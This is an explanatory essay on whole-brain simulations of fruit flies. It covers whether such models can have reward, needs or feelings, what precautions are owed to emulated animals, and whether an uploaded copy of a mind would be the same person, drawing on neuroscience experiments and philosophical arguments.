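Asis's simulated fly also responds to whether punishment coincides with the odour, as a learner should. When the program punished the fly each time it reached the odour, the fly ended up walking 0.28 mm per second more slowly than one whose synapses could not change. When the program punished the fly at the far end of the corridor instead, the fly slowed by only 0.04 mm per second, despite receiving four to five times as many punishments.

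In the experiment, "punishment" means that 12 of the simulated fly's dopamine neurons fire. In a living fly, an electric shock also threatens the body, and sugar replaces energy the body has used. Some theories of reward treat these effects on the body as essential to what makes a punishment bad or a reward good.

In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a theory that derives reward from need. An animal has several internal quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, and each has an ideal value. The animal's "drive" measures how far it is from these ideals:

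D = (Σ |h* − h|^n)^(1/m)

Here h is the current value of a quantity, h* is its ideal value, and the constants n and m set how steeply drive grows with the distance between them. The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

If energy is the only quantity, and n is 4 and m is 2, drive is the square of the deficit. For an animal that is four units short, one unit of food lowers the drive from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. For an animal one unit short, the same food gives a reward of 1. If the animal is already full, the food raises the drive from 0 to 1, so the reward is −1. The reward for food now depends on the state of the body, so the programmer no longer chooses it. Keramati and Gutkin showed that, under their assumptions, an animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the ideal state.

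Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued in 2019 that machines could acquire something similar. They proposed robots made of soft materials that can be damaged, with sensors throughout. The robots would have to keep their own condition within safe limits, which would give them motivation and a way to evaluate their actions. On this view, a system with nothing to maintain can have a teaching signal, but that signal is only part of reward.

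However, the link to need can't be very tight. Rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but supplies no energy, and flies have separate dopamine neurons for sweetness and for nutrient value. Keramati and Gutkin can explain saccharin because they assume that an animal estimates from taste what a food will do for its body, and such estimates can be wrong. Explaining why a living fly learns when an experimenter activates its dopamine neurons directly is harder, since this meets no need and there is no taste to mislead the fly. A defender could say that the dopamine system exists because it usually helps flies meet their needs. By that reasoning, the simulated circuit copies a system that evolved to serve needs, but the simulated body has no needs.

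Functionalists have an obvious reply, which is that a simulated body can have simulated needs. A modeller could give the fly an energy store E that changes as

dE/dt = food eaten − resting cost − cost of movement

and end the run if E reached zero. Low energy could make the sugar neurons more sensitive, as hunger does in a fly, and the change in drive could set the dopamine signal. The simulated sugar would then restore something that the simulated fly had lost. A simulated storm can flood the simulated towns in its path, and in the same way a simulated famine could starve this fly.

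A critic would say that the simulated fly needs energy only because a programmer wrote a rule that stops the run when its energy level, E, reaches zero. The computer uses electricity whether the fly is full or starving, and nothing in it breaks down when E falls. A robot that has to find its own charger is an intermediate case. If it fails, it loses power, but its parts stay intact and someone can recharge it, whereas a living fly that starves dies.

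If functional role is the standard, the reply succeeds as long as the simulated need has the right effects. The need would have to change which foods the fly seeks, how hard it works for them and how much it values what it has already learned to expect. That would give the model motivation as well as a teaching signal. The reply does not satisfy someone who thinks a need requires a body that would fall apart if the need went unmet, because simulating the upkeep of a body does not keep a real body together, just as simulating rain does not make anything wet.

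A single energy variable would only begin to reproduce the mechanism in a living fly. Eon Systems lists hunger, satiety, arousal, mating state, egg-laying state and recent sensory history among the things that change how a fly responds to the same stimulus.

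## Whether a simulated animal could feel reward

When Asis's program activates a simulated fly's punishment neurons, the fly learns to slow down near an odour. It might also feel something bad. However, living flies may feel nothing, in which case even a perfect copy presumably would not either. If living flies do have feelings, a simulation might still lack them, even if it reproduces all the behaviour that goes with them. "Feeling" here means subjective experience, so a felt reward is a pleasure, not just a teaching signal or a motivation.

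### Whether living insects feel anything

The best-known argument that insects have subjective experience comes from Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*. They build on the neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory that the vertebrate midbrain combines what an animal senses with the position and needs of its body, producing a model of the animal moving through space from its own point of view. Barron and Klein argue that such a model is sufficient for subjective experience, and that insect brains build one too, using quite different structures. A moving animal needs the model to tell changes in the world from changes caused by its own movement, and to find places it can't currently see. Barron and Klein do not extend the argument to nematodes, because a hungry nematode mostly just moves around more, whereas a hungry bee can fly back to flowers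 it remembers.

Several critics questioned whether the midbrain has this role and whether anything in an insect's brain produces experience. In their *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse* (2016), Klein and Barron acknowledged that nobody has solved the "hard problem" of why any brain activity is felt. Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg were mostly supportive, but they thought the case relied on controversial parts of Merker's theory. The theory seems to imply that a robot with a good enough model of itself in space would have experiences. Some people will see this as a reason to doubt the theory, and others as a reason to take seriously the possibility that simulated flies have experiences.

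Behavioural experiments, which do not depend on Merker's work, look for effects that accompany feelings in people. In 2016, Cwyn Solvi, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka trained bumblebees to expect sugar water at a marker of one colour and plain water at a marker of another. They then gave some of the bees an unexpected 5-microlitre drop of strong sugar solution and showed them a marker of an in-between colour. The bees given the drop flew to the in-between marker sooner, as if they were more optimistic. They also went back to foraging sooner after the researchers briefly trapped them to imitate a spider attack. A drug that blocks dopamine removed these effects. This makes the result harder to interpret, because in rats dopamine affects "wanting" much more clearly than "liking", so the drop may have made the bees keener without making them feel good.

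In 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues studied something closer to pain by letting bumblebees choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to 55 °C. When both held equally strong sugar solution, the bees mostly avoided the heat. When the researchers weakened the solution in the unheated feeders, the bees used the hot ones more. The bees recognised the feeders by colour, so they were weighing remembered heat against remembered sugar, which a simple withdrawal reflex could not do. Still, a program could make the same trade-off by subtracting one number from another, and the researchers did not claim to have proved that bees feel pain.

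Some similar evidence comes from flies. In 2015, William Gibson and colleagues repeatedly passed a shadow over feeding flies. The flies scattered, and they took longer to return to the food the more often the shadow had passed. The threat evidently put them in a state that continued after the shadow was gone.

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) describes an experiment by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues that links reward in flies to attention. They showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. Normally, a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second in the fly's brain synchronized with the large object's flicker. After the researchers had paired the small object with activation of a reward circuit, the rhythm was more likely to synchronize with the small object's flicker instead. So reward can change what a fly attends to as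 well as what it does, though attention may not require experience either.

None of these results is decisive, but together they make it reasonable to take seriously the possibility that insects have feelings. The evidence is stronger for bees than for flies, and weaker still for nematodes.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

If flies do feel, the main argument that a good enough simulation would feel too is a thought experiment about people. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle that any two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences. A system's organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on inputs and earlier states. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. The argument goes as follows:

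1. Suppose the principle is false, so that a silicon copy of someone's brain could have the same organisation and feel nothing.
2. Replace the person's neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same local job. The person's organisation and behaviour stay the same throughout.
3. Experience must disappear somewhere along the way. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature is so abrupt.
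4. So experience would have to fade. Halfway through, the person might be at a basketball game, seeing the players' uniforms as a dull pink while sincerely calling them bright red.
5. This person would be perfectly rational but wrong about almost everything they were experiencing. Chalmers finds that very implausible, so he concludes that experience would not fade and that the silicon copy would feel what the person felt.

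In a second version, a switch alternates control between a small part of the brain and a chip that does the same job. If the chip produced blue experiences where the neurons produced red ones, flipping the switch would change the person's experience of an apple from red to blue. Yet the person would not notice, because noticing would require a change in organisation.

John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which patients realise with horror that they are going blind but hear themselves say that they can see. Chalmers replies that the horror and the new belief would need some physical basis, which the remaining neurons can't provide because they are doing just what they did before.

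The last step is the weakest. Chalmers supports it by pointing out that people who are badly wrong about their own experience, such as blind people who insist they can see, have impaired reasoning. But all the evidence about the link between judgment and experience comes from brains made of neurons. Ned Block has objected that the argument begs the question, because it assumes the link would also hold in a half-silicon brain, which is close to what it was meant to establish.

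It's also hard to apply the argument to a fly. The person at the basketball game is a strange case because they keep making false judgments about their experience. A fly probably makes no such judgments, so its experience could fade without the fly being wrong about anything. Chalmers would therefore have to establish the principle for people first and then extend it to flies.

Godfrey-Smith instead disputes the second step, arguing that no chip would do exactly what a neuron does. Its timing would differ at least slightly, and as more neurons were replaced, the differences would add up, both inside the brain and in behaviour. There would then be less reason to assume that experience stayed the same. Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy, so a chip only has to stay within the range of what the neuron might have done anyway. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change each time they are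 used, so even small differences can compound.

The current fly models would fail at the second step much more obviously. The feeding neuron Usnea seems to work partly by releasing neuropeptides. If someone replaced a living fly's Usnea neurons with chips running the leaky integrate-and-fire equations, the chips would transmit spikes but release no neuropeptides, and the fly would probably feed less readily. Its organisation would have changed, so we could no longer use Chalmers's principle to draw conclusions about its experience.

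Even if the principle is true, it might never apply to a computer. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can have the necessary organisation.

### Living bodies and brain rhythms

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends the view that only living things, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. He argues that simulating a brain is guaranteed to produce experience only if experience is a kind of computation, like addition but unlike rain, and he thinks people have too readily assumed that it is.

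Seth's positive case bears directly on reward. It starts from the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory input and correct the predictions. Some predictions concern the inside of the body, and they serve to keep it in a healthy range rather than to find out what is there. Seth suggests that this is why emotions feel good or bad, whereas when we see a table, we mostly learn where it is. He traces the same regulation down to single cells, which continually rebuild themselves. Some of a neuron's spikes may even help protect it from damaging chemicals, so we cannot cleanly separate the signals it sends from the work of keeping itself alive.

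If Seth is right, sugar could feel good only to something that is alive, and giving a simulated fly an energy store would not let it feel reward. He allows that a machine, even one not based on carbon, might be conscious if it were alive in the relevant sense. He also says that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

Other researchers have questioned whether the conclusion follows from these biological facts. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* argues that anyone is very unlikely to be able to set convincing limits yet on what a conscious system could be made of, given how much very simple systems and mixtures of living and engineered material can do.

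Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees with Seth that biology matters but doubts that prediction explains why. A male funnel-web spider can spend years safely in its burrow, where little surprises it, but it has to leave to mate. A coral that releases its eggs and sperm at the right moment never finds out whether they met any from other corals. In both cases the action matters because of what it achieves, whether or not it makes the animal's future sensations more predictable. The objection weakens Seth's explanation of how feelings of good and bad are connected to the state of the body, but not his observation that the two are closely connected.

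In an earlier paper, *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith also tried to explain experience as arising in living, metabolising systems. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), he emphasises electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of a brain, which he distinguishes from the spikes that neurons send one another. He thinks a computer can reproduce the spiking network fairly well, since its hardware can really pass signals from one unit to the next. He thinks the rhythms are harder to reproduce, because they consist of charged particles moving back and forth across billions of cell membranes. A program can calculate what the rhythms would do, but this gives the computer only a description of them and doesn't produce the rhythms themselves. He adds that different hardware, with something like cell membranes, might have real rhythms.

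Flies are one of his main examples because their rhythms change with attention, sleep and anaesthesia, much as a person's do. He therefore thinks people have more reason to be careful with flies than with today's computers, whatever program they run. The whole-brain fly models described here are spiking networks, so in his view they include only one of the two kinds of activity that matter.

But the evidence that the rhythms matter is mostly correlational, so they may be a by-product. Grabowska and colleagues changed the fly's attention and saw the rhythm change, but a more convincing experiment would change the rhythm and see whether attention followed. Block has also objected that electric lights flicker all day at rates that ought to disturb such rhythms, yet people's experience does not obviously change.

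### A perfect simulation without experience

Integrated information theory identifies experience with the pattern of causes and effects among a system's physical parts. It would deny feelings to a simulated fly because of the causal structure of the computer running it, not because the fly isn't alive. The theory uses a quantity called Φ, which is roughly how far the system as a whole determines its own past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. A network in which signals only travel forward has a Φ of zero, and one with many feedback loops can have a high Φ.

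A fly's brain has many loops, but in a computer simulating it, those loops exist only among the numbers in memory. Physically, the computer consists of transistors that fetch, update and store those numbers in much the same way whether they represent a fly's brain or a spreadsheet. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked through a small example in which a standard computer simulates a simple integrated system. The computer and the system do the same thing, but *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) reports that their causal structures differ fundamentally. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) spells out the implication that a conventional computer would lack consciousness even if it simulated a human brain perfectly.

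Under integrated information theory, the answer could depend on the hardware. If engineers built a separate physical circuit for every neuron in the fly connectome and wired the circuits together like the fly's neurons, the theory might well imply that the result has experiences. The Loihi 2 chips that have run the fly model do not have a separate circuit for each neuron, because each core updates many simulated neurons in turn.

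The theory is very controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that, by its measure, some simple arrangements of logic gates would be more conscious than a person. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, object that treating transistors as the basic units is itself an outsider's choice, and that some combination of hardware states might better capture how the system is organised. The theory also allows experience at only one level of detail in a system, the one with the most integrated information. Kanai and Ma think a simulation could have experience at the coarser level of its simulated neurons, whatever happens among the transistors.

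### Why a functionalist can say no

Kanai and Ma are functionalists with a strict standard for when a system has a brain's organisation. Its internal states must cause one another and respond to interventions as the brain's do. It isn't enough that someone can interpret the states as having that organisation. A film of brain activity fails this standard, and so does a file containing a connectome. A running simulation may pass, depending on how it works.

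They also allow for imperfect copies. Let *d*(organisation) measure how much two systems differ in organisation, and *d*(experience) how much they differ in experience. If experience is stable under small changes, there is some constant L for which

d(experience) ≤ L × d(organisation)

A simulation that is close enough to a fly would then have experiences close to the fly's. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that their results follow almost directly from their definitions. The inequality can't be applied until someone decides which differences in organisation count, and that is the whole difficulty. If L is very large, even a small omission could matter, and the omissions in today's fly models are not small.

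One of these omissions might involve a lasting internal state. A drop of sugar changed how Solvi and colleagues' bees dealt with something else afterwards, so it must have altered such a state. In Shiu and colleagues' brain model, the effects of an input fade within tens of milliseconds unless the neurons keep exciting one another. Asis's model has a lasting memory, but punishment only changes how the simulated fly responds to an odour and doesn't produce anything like a bad mood.

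Dopamine and other modulators help produce states such as reward in living animals by changing how whole groups of neurons respond, but Shiu and colleagues' model leaves out this modulation. The fly models also do not reliably produce their own reward and punishment signals. Even when a program switches on the punishment neurons, this causes few of the other effects that a shock has on a living fly.

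A student can calculate the prediction errors for the monkey's juice with a pencil. Those errors are a teaching signal, but few functionalists would say that the worksheet, or the student and worksheet together, feels pleasure from the juice. This counts against the more generous functionalist view that anything with a teaching signal has a little feeling.

The bee experiments also suggest a way to test a better fly model. A modeller could give it a drop of simulated sugar and see whether this changes its response to an ambiguous cue, then block dopamine and see whether the change disappears. If the model passed without anyone programming the result or training it on the test, a functionalist would have reason to wonder whether it felt something, but Seth would not, because he doesn't think functional role alone is enough for feeling.

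### The tortured fly and the precautionary principle

The question became public in September 2026, after hobbyists connected a fly connectome to Doom and other video games. Mineault reports that a Reddit user worried that people were torturing the virtual fly. Others have wondered whether running millions of simulated flies in ideal conditions would add to the world's happiness. Mineault responded that "virtual fly brains are not conscious".

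That is very probably right about the models people were running, since they lack something important on each of the views above. But his reasons mostly concern what the models leave out, so they would weaken as modellers filled the gaps, unless Seth, Godfrey-Smith or the integrated information theorists are right that this kind of machine can't feel at all. McClelland (2024) argues in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* that the biological and functionalist camps both overestimate what the evidence shows, and that the only justifiable position is to admit that we do not know.

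Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes that researchers facing that uncertainty assume an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. If they would need to justify an experiment on a living mouse, they should justify it for an emulated one, and they should give the emulation something equivalent to a painkiller. Sandberg reasons that treating an unfeeling program too well is a smaller mistake than mistreating something that suffers.

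Jonathan Birch takes a similar approach in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He argues for precautions towards any "sentience candidate", meaning a being that could realistically have feelings and about which we know enough to choose sensible precautions. He counts insects among them. He thinks scientists who emulate a candidate animal's brain should treat the emulation as a candidate too. The precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and he wants panels of ordinary citizens to help decide what is proportionate.

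Sandberg's rule of treating a simulated animal like the real one would currently give a simulated fly almost no protection. Most laws on animal experiments leave out insects, and laboratories kill fruit flies in huge numbers without seeking approval. The rule would protect an emulated mouse much more. Neither proposal clearly covers today's fly models, which are far from emulating a whole animal.

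Precaution also has drawbacks. Seth warns that caring about machines that feel nothing could divert attention and resources from people and animals that do feel. If simulated flies could replace living ones in some experiments, strict rules for simulations might lead researchers to use more living animals. That would do more harm than good if Godfrey-Smith is right that living animals deserve more caution than simulated ones.

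It is also unclear how to count simulated animals. To find the neurons that drive the proboscis, Shiu and colleagues activated 200 neurons one at a time and ran each test 30 times. These 6,000 runs, each simulating one second, could count as 6,000 very short lives or as 100 minutes of one fly's life. Ending a run may not matter much in itself, though pain during the run would. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that an emulation can have a "partial death", in which it is restored from a backup and loses only its most recent memories.

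Pain relief could in principle work better in an emulation than in an animal, because a modeller who knew which circuits produced pain could silence them completely and without side effects. In Asis's fly, the obvious candidates are the 12 punishment neurons. But the fly learns to avoid the odour only because these neurons fire, so silencing them would also prevent the learning that the experiment depends on.

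## Whether a faithful digital copy of a mind would be that mind

"Uploading" usually means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Someone who says an upload of a woman called Anna would be Anna claims that the upload has a mind, that its mind is like hers, and that it is her.

Evidence that a simulated fly feels something would not establish that it feels what a fly feels. Even if its mind were exactly like a real fly's, they might still be two minds. Philosophers distinguish being exactly alike from being one and the same thing. Two copies of a novel, for example, have the same words, but spilling coffee on one does not stain the other.

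Experiments can show how closely an upload resembles Anna, but they can't show directly that it is her. An upload with all her memories would say it was Anna whether it was or not.

### Memories and bodies

Many philosophers think that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people at different times have a psychological connection if, for example, the later one remembers what the earlier one did or carries out the earlier one's intention. They are strongly connected if there are at least half as many of these connections from one day to the next as in an ordinary life. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so a woman of 80 can be continuous with a girl of five whose life she has forgotten.

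Whether Anna could survive as an upload then depends on which causes of continuity count. She could not if her memories have to last in the usual way, through the survival of her brain, but a scanner and a computer might be enough if any reliable cause will do.

Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is an animal, and that an animal continues to exist as long as it is alive, with or without its memories. The human animal sitting in your chair has your brain, so presumably it thinks. If you were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and you could hardly know which one you were. On this view, destroying Anna's brain to scan it kills her, and the resulting program is not her. Olson has to accept that if surgeons moved Anna's cerebrum into another body, along with all her memories, Anna would stay behind in the body without a cerebrum.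 Many people find that harder to believe than the possibility of uploading.

### Two copies from one scan

Suppose the scan destroys Anna's brain and a company runs the resulting file on two computers, one in Oslo and one in Lima. Both copies remember walking into the clinic, and neither has a better claim to be Anna. Call Anna A and the copies B and C. If she is both of them, then

A = B and A = C, so B = C

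But B and C can't be the same person, because the company could switch off B while C carried on.

One response is that continuity preserves identity only when it does not branch, so neither copy is Anna. On this view, Anna's survival in Oslo depends on whether someone starts a computer in Lima. Read strictly, the rule also means that if Anna had a harmless scan and walked home, she would cease to exist if anyone ran the file. Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory avoids this result by identifying Anna with whichever candidate is most closely continuous with the original, which here would be the woman who walked home.

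Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a person's brain into a different body. If the person would survive when only one transplant worked, it is hard to see why two successful transplants should be as bad as death. Likewise, Anna is related to both B and C in the way that makes ordinary survival worth caring about, even if she is identical to neither.

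This is less comforting if Anna survives the scan and then learns that she will die within a week while B lives on. Parfit discussed a similar case and thought such a death would be about as good as ordinary survival. Most people would probably still be afraid. Parfit would attribute their fear to a mistaken belief that survival involves some further fact beyond the physical and psychological ones.

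Michael Cerullo proposed in 2015 that a person can continue in more than one successor. On his theory, psychological branching identity, Anna's consciousness continues in both B and C, who are separate people from then on. If B will wake up in pain and C in comfort, Anna should expect both, although nobody will experience both. To avoid the contradiction above, "continues as" has to be a relation more like descent, which can link one person to two different people, than like strict identity. The theory is then consistent, but it is close to Parfit's view with a broader use of the word "identity".

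The views give different answers to the three cases:

| View | One copy, original destroyed | Two copies, original destroyed | One copy, original survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without branching | the copy is Anna | neither copy is Anna | the copy is not Anna |
| Animal continuity | the copy is not Anna | neither copy is Anna | only the original is Anna |
| Branching identity | the copy is Anna | both copies continue Anna | the original and the copy both continue Anna |

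### Fast and slow uploading

David Chalmers gives an argument on each side in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). The pessimistic argument starts from a case in which the scan leaves the original person unharmed. The copy is then evidently someone else, and killing the original person would not turn the copy into them, so destructive uploading is a form of death.

The optimistic argument replaces the brain slowly, with 1% becoming silicon each month for 100 months. If D₀ is the person at the start and Dₙ the person after n months, then

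Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ for every n from 0 to 99, so D₁₀₀ = D₀

If a person survives gradual uploading, perhaps they would also survive instant uploading. The gradual process could be sped up to take an hour, and then a second, and there seems to be no particular speed at which the person would start to die. Chalmers was fairly confident that someone could survive gradual uploading, but he was unsure about destructive uploading.

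Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider objected in 2012 that ordinary things move through space along a continuous path. If a scanner destroys a brain in one room and a computer starts up in another, the person would have to jump between them, and with two copies she would have to jump to two places at once. They think the computer more likely runs a copy. Their objection is weaker against replacing neurons inside the skull, where any jump would be short.

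Keith Wiley and Randal Koene replied that anyone who accepts gradual replacement should also accept scanning and copying. The two procedures differ in how many neurons change at once, how long each is inactive and how far away its replacement is. All three can vary smoothly, and it would be strange if Anna died because a chip was two metres from her head instead of two millimetres. This is a good argument against treating the procedures differently, but someone who is certain that scanning kills Anna can use it to conclude that gradual replacement kills her slowly.

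In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and Chalmers, roughly half of the philosophers who answered the question thought that a person whose brain was replaced with a digital emulation would die, and about a quarter thought the person would survive.

All of these arguments assume a copy with Anna's own memories and habits. Researchers could use flies to begin testing whether a brain map and a set of equations could produce such a copy.

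### What makes one fly different from another

Flies with the same genes, raised in the same conditions, still develop lasting individual habits. Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020) traced one such habit to brain wiring. They put single flies in an arena between two black stripes that the flies could see but not reach, so each fly walked back and forth. Some flies took a narrow path and others wandered, and each walked much the same way when tested again days later. Breeding from the straightest walkers did not produce straighter offspring.

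The difference depended on the dorsal cluster neurons, which connect the two sides of the visual system. Chance events during development leave each fly with a different number of these neurons and a different arrangement on each side. Among 103 flies, those with more lopsided wiring walked straighter. The correlation was −0.67, so the asymmetry accounted for about 45% of the variation in how straight they walked. When the researchers silenced the neurons, the correlation vanished.

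Individual flies also differ in whether they tend to turn left or right. De Bivort, Buchanan and colleagues measured this bias in Y-shaped mazes in *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies* (2022). Some of the same researchers had earlier linked a fly's turning bias to a left-right difference in the density of certain synapses.

For smell, the link to structure is weaker. In *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025) let genetically identical flies choose between two unpleasant odours, then recorded the projection neurons, which carry odour signals deeper into the brain. These neurons' responses accounted for about 20% of the variation in preference among 69 flies. In another 53 flies, the density of a protein at the synapses onto the projection neurons accounted for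 about 9%. Noisy measurements lower both figures. The group estimated that the 20% would be 46% with perfect measurements, with an uncertainty range of 6% to 90%.

A good connectome should capture the lopsided dorsal cluster neurons, because they differ in where their fibres go. It should also capture oddities such as extra neurons. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* reports a brain with two DPM neurons on one side instead of the usual one. The smell preference would be harder to capture, because it seems to depend partly on how densely a protein is packed at synapses.

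### A model of a fly or of that fly

Most fly models combine one animal's wiring with generic neurons, so what they reproduce may be typical of flies in general. The feeding response, for example, survived when Muñoz Arias swapped neurons' partners within each cell type, so it can't be used to tell the mapped fly from another whose wiring differs only in that way. The leg reflex depended more on exact partners, but nobody knows how strongly the mapped flies resisted a push on their legs, so we can't check whether a model matches them.

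An apparent difference between two flies may come from how their brains were mapped. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* compares nine versions of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading, taken from four flies. Using a different program to detect synapses in the FlyWire images changed the circuit by 78 to 83% of the smallest difference between any two flies. One of the two programs is fairly old, so newer ones might agree more closely.

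The researchers then trained a network on each fly's wiring to remember a heading. After 40 time steps, the successful networks were off by 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. Making every connection 1% stronger or weaker raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. When the researchers moved a network's trained settings onto another fly's wiring, the typical error was 82 to 92 degrees, close to the 90 degrees expected from guessing.

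Training with added noise made the networks more robust, and readjusting about 30 numbers, one per cell type, helped further. The median error was still 61 degrees on a map of the same fly made with a different synapse detector, and 57 degrees on a map of a different fly, so the models did no better when the fly was the same. A living fly's compass drifts gradually in the dark, so it presumably doesn't need such exact tuning. To copy one fly, a modeller has to show that the copy resembles that fly more than it resembles others, and that this remains true when someone maps the fly again.

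### Training a fly and then mapping it

Memory offers a more direct test, because an experimenter can choose what the fly learns. It is the fly's version of the childhood memory in the diary example that Zanichelli and colleagues give. The experiment could go like this:

1. Give ten genetically identical flies electric shocks, half of them with odour X and half with odour Y. Check the next day that each fly avoids the right odour.
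2. Map each fly's mushroom body, where such memories form, together with the neurons that bring it odour signals. Give the maps to modellers without telling them which fly learned what.
3. Run each model with both odours and no learning rule. The odour that excites the approach neurons less should be the one that came with shocks.
4. Compare the modellers' answers with the training records.

Guessing would get at least nine of the ten flies right about 1% of the time (11 in 1,024). The modellers would have to finalise all their settings, including the edits that let current models distinguish odours at all, before they saw the maps.

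A further control would test whether the memory is specific to the individual fly. The connections that carry odour signals to the Kenyon cells are largely random, so the same odour activates different Kenyon cells in each fly. If the modellers combined one fly's learned output synapses with another fly's input wiring, the memory should disappear.

The test could fail even if the memory is physically present in the brain. A synapse that has weakened because it releases less transmitter may look the same under an electron microscope, and a model that only counts synapses would miss the change. Expansion microscopy would improve the chances of success because it can also show proteins at each synapse. If the test failed with synapse counts but succeeded with protein data, it would show what a faithful copy has to include.

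Nobody seems to have tested whether a simulated brain keeps the memories of the animal it was copied from. Asis trained a fly model after building it, so the model's memories did not come from the fly whose wiring it used.

The closest results come from studies that looked for traces of learning without running a model. *Sleep is required to consolidate odor memory and remodel olfactory synapses* reports that worms trained with the odour butanone had a weaker fluorescent signal at the synapses between two identified types of neuron. This was a difference between groups of worms, so it does not show that anyone could tell what a single worm had learned by examining it. In mice, Marco Uytiepo and colleagues used electron microscopy to compare hippocampal neurons that had been active during learning with others that had not. The active neurons had more contact points that each served several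 neighbouring cells. This suggests that they took part in learning, but does not show what the mouse learned. Carboncopies Foundation's *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) was a journal club on that paper, held as part of a contest to go further than the paper did.

According to Preserving Hope's *The Brain Preservation Foundation*, the foundation's contest will pay $100,000 to whoever first reads a "non-trivial" memory from a brain's wiring diagram alone. Announcing the prize, Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) called the existing evidence "nowhere near sufficient" to prove that the structures it wants to preserve hold our memories. It gave a mouse's fear of a sound as an example of a simple memory that would count, so a fly's fear of an odour might count too. The prize was still on offer in December 2025, when Middlebrooks (2025) introduced a panel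 of five experts on the problem in *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* They discussed obstacles including the slow work of correcting the maps and the lack of an agreed definition of a memory.

### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, conducted between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Only 12% and 7% of those invited responded, respectively, and about a quarter of respondents did not finish. Two of the three authors work for organisations involved in brain preservation or related research, but invitees were told only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory.

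There is good evidence that long-term memory does not depend on continuous brain activity. People keep their memories after surgery in which deep cooling stops the brain's electrical activity. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes worms that still showed a learned behaviour after freezing and revival, although nobody has independently repeated that experiment. In the survey, 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memory is mainly based on lasting changes in neurons' connections and synaptic strengths, rather than on molecular details within cells.

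They were less sure that anyone could read a memory from such a structure. Asked about a perfect snapshot of a brain, including its individual molecules, 45.6% agreed that at least one specific memory could in principle be recovered from it, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be needed, 46.5% chose recordings of the brain's changing activity, the most common answer.

The survey then asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions with aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, a method that chemically fixes the tissue and then stores it at very low temperature:

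| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Could someone in theory decode at least some long-term memories from it? | 41% |
| Could it yield an emulation with the animal's remembered behaviour, using activity recordings only from other members of its species? | 40% |
| The same, with recordings from the animal itself and a structural map that is detailed enough? | 62% |

The answers behind the 41% figure clustered around 10% and around 75%. The memory specialists gave a lower median than the conference group (30% versus 50%), but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance.

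The gap between 40% and 62% shows that the respondents evidently thought recordings from the individual would help a great deal, but hardly any fly models have them. The 62% figure concerns only whether an emulation would behave as the animal's memories would make it behave. Olson could accept that figure, or a much higher one, and still deny that the emulation was the same animal.

The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a worm would be emulated by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. The trained-fly test could come much sooner, since it needs only a small part of each fly's brain.
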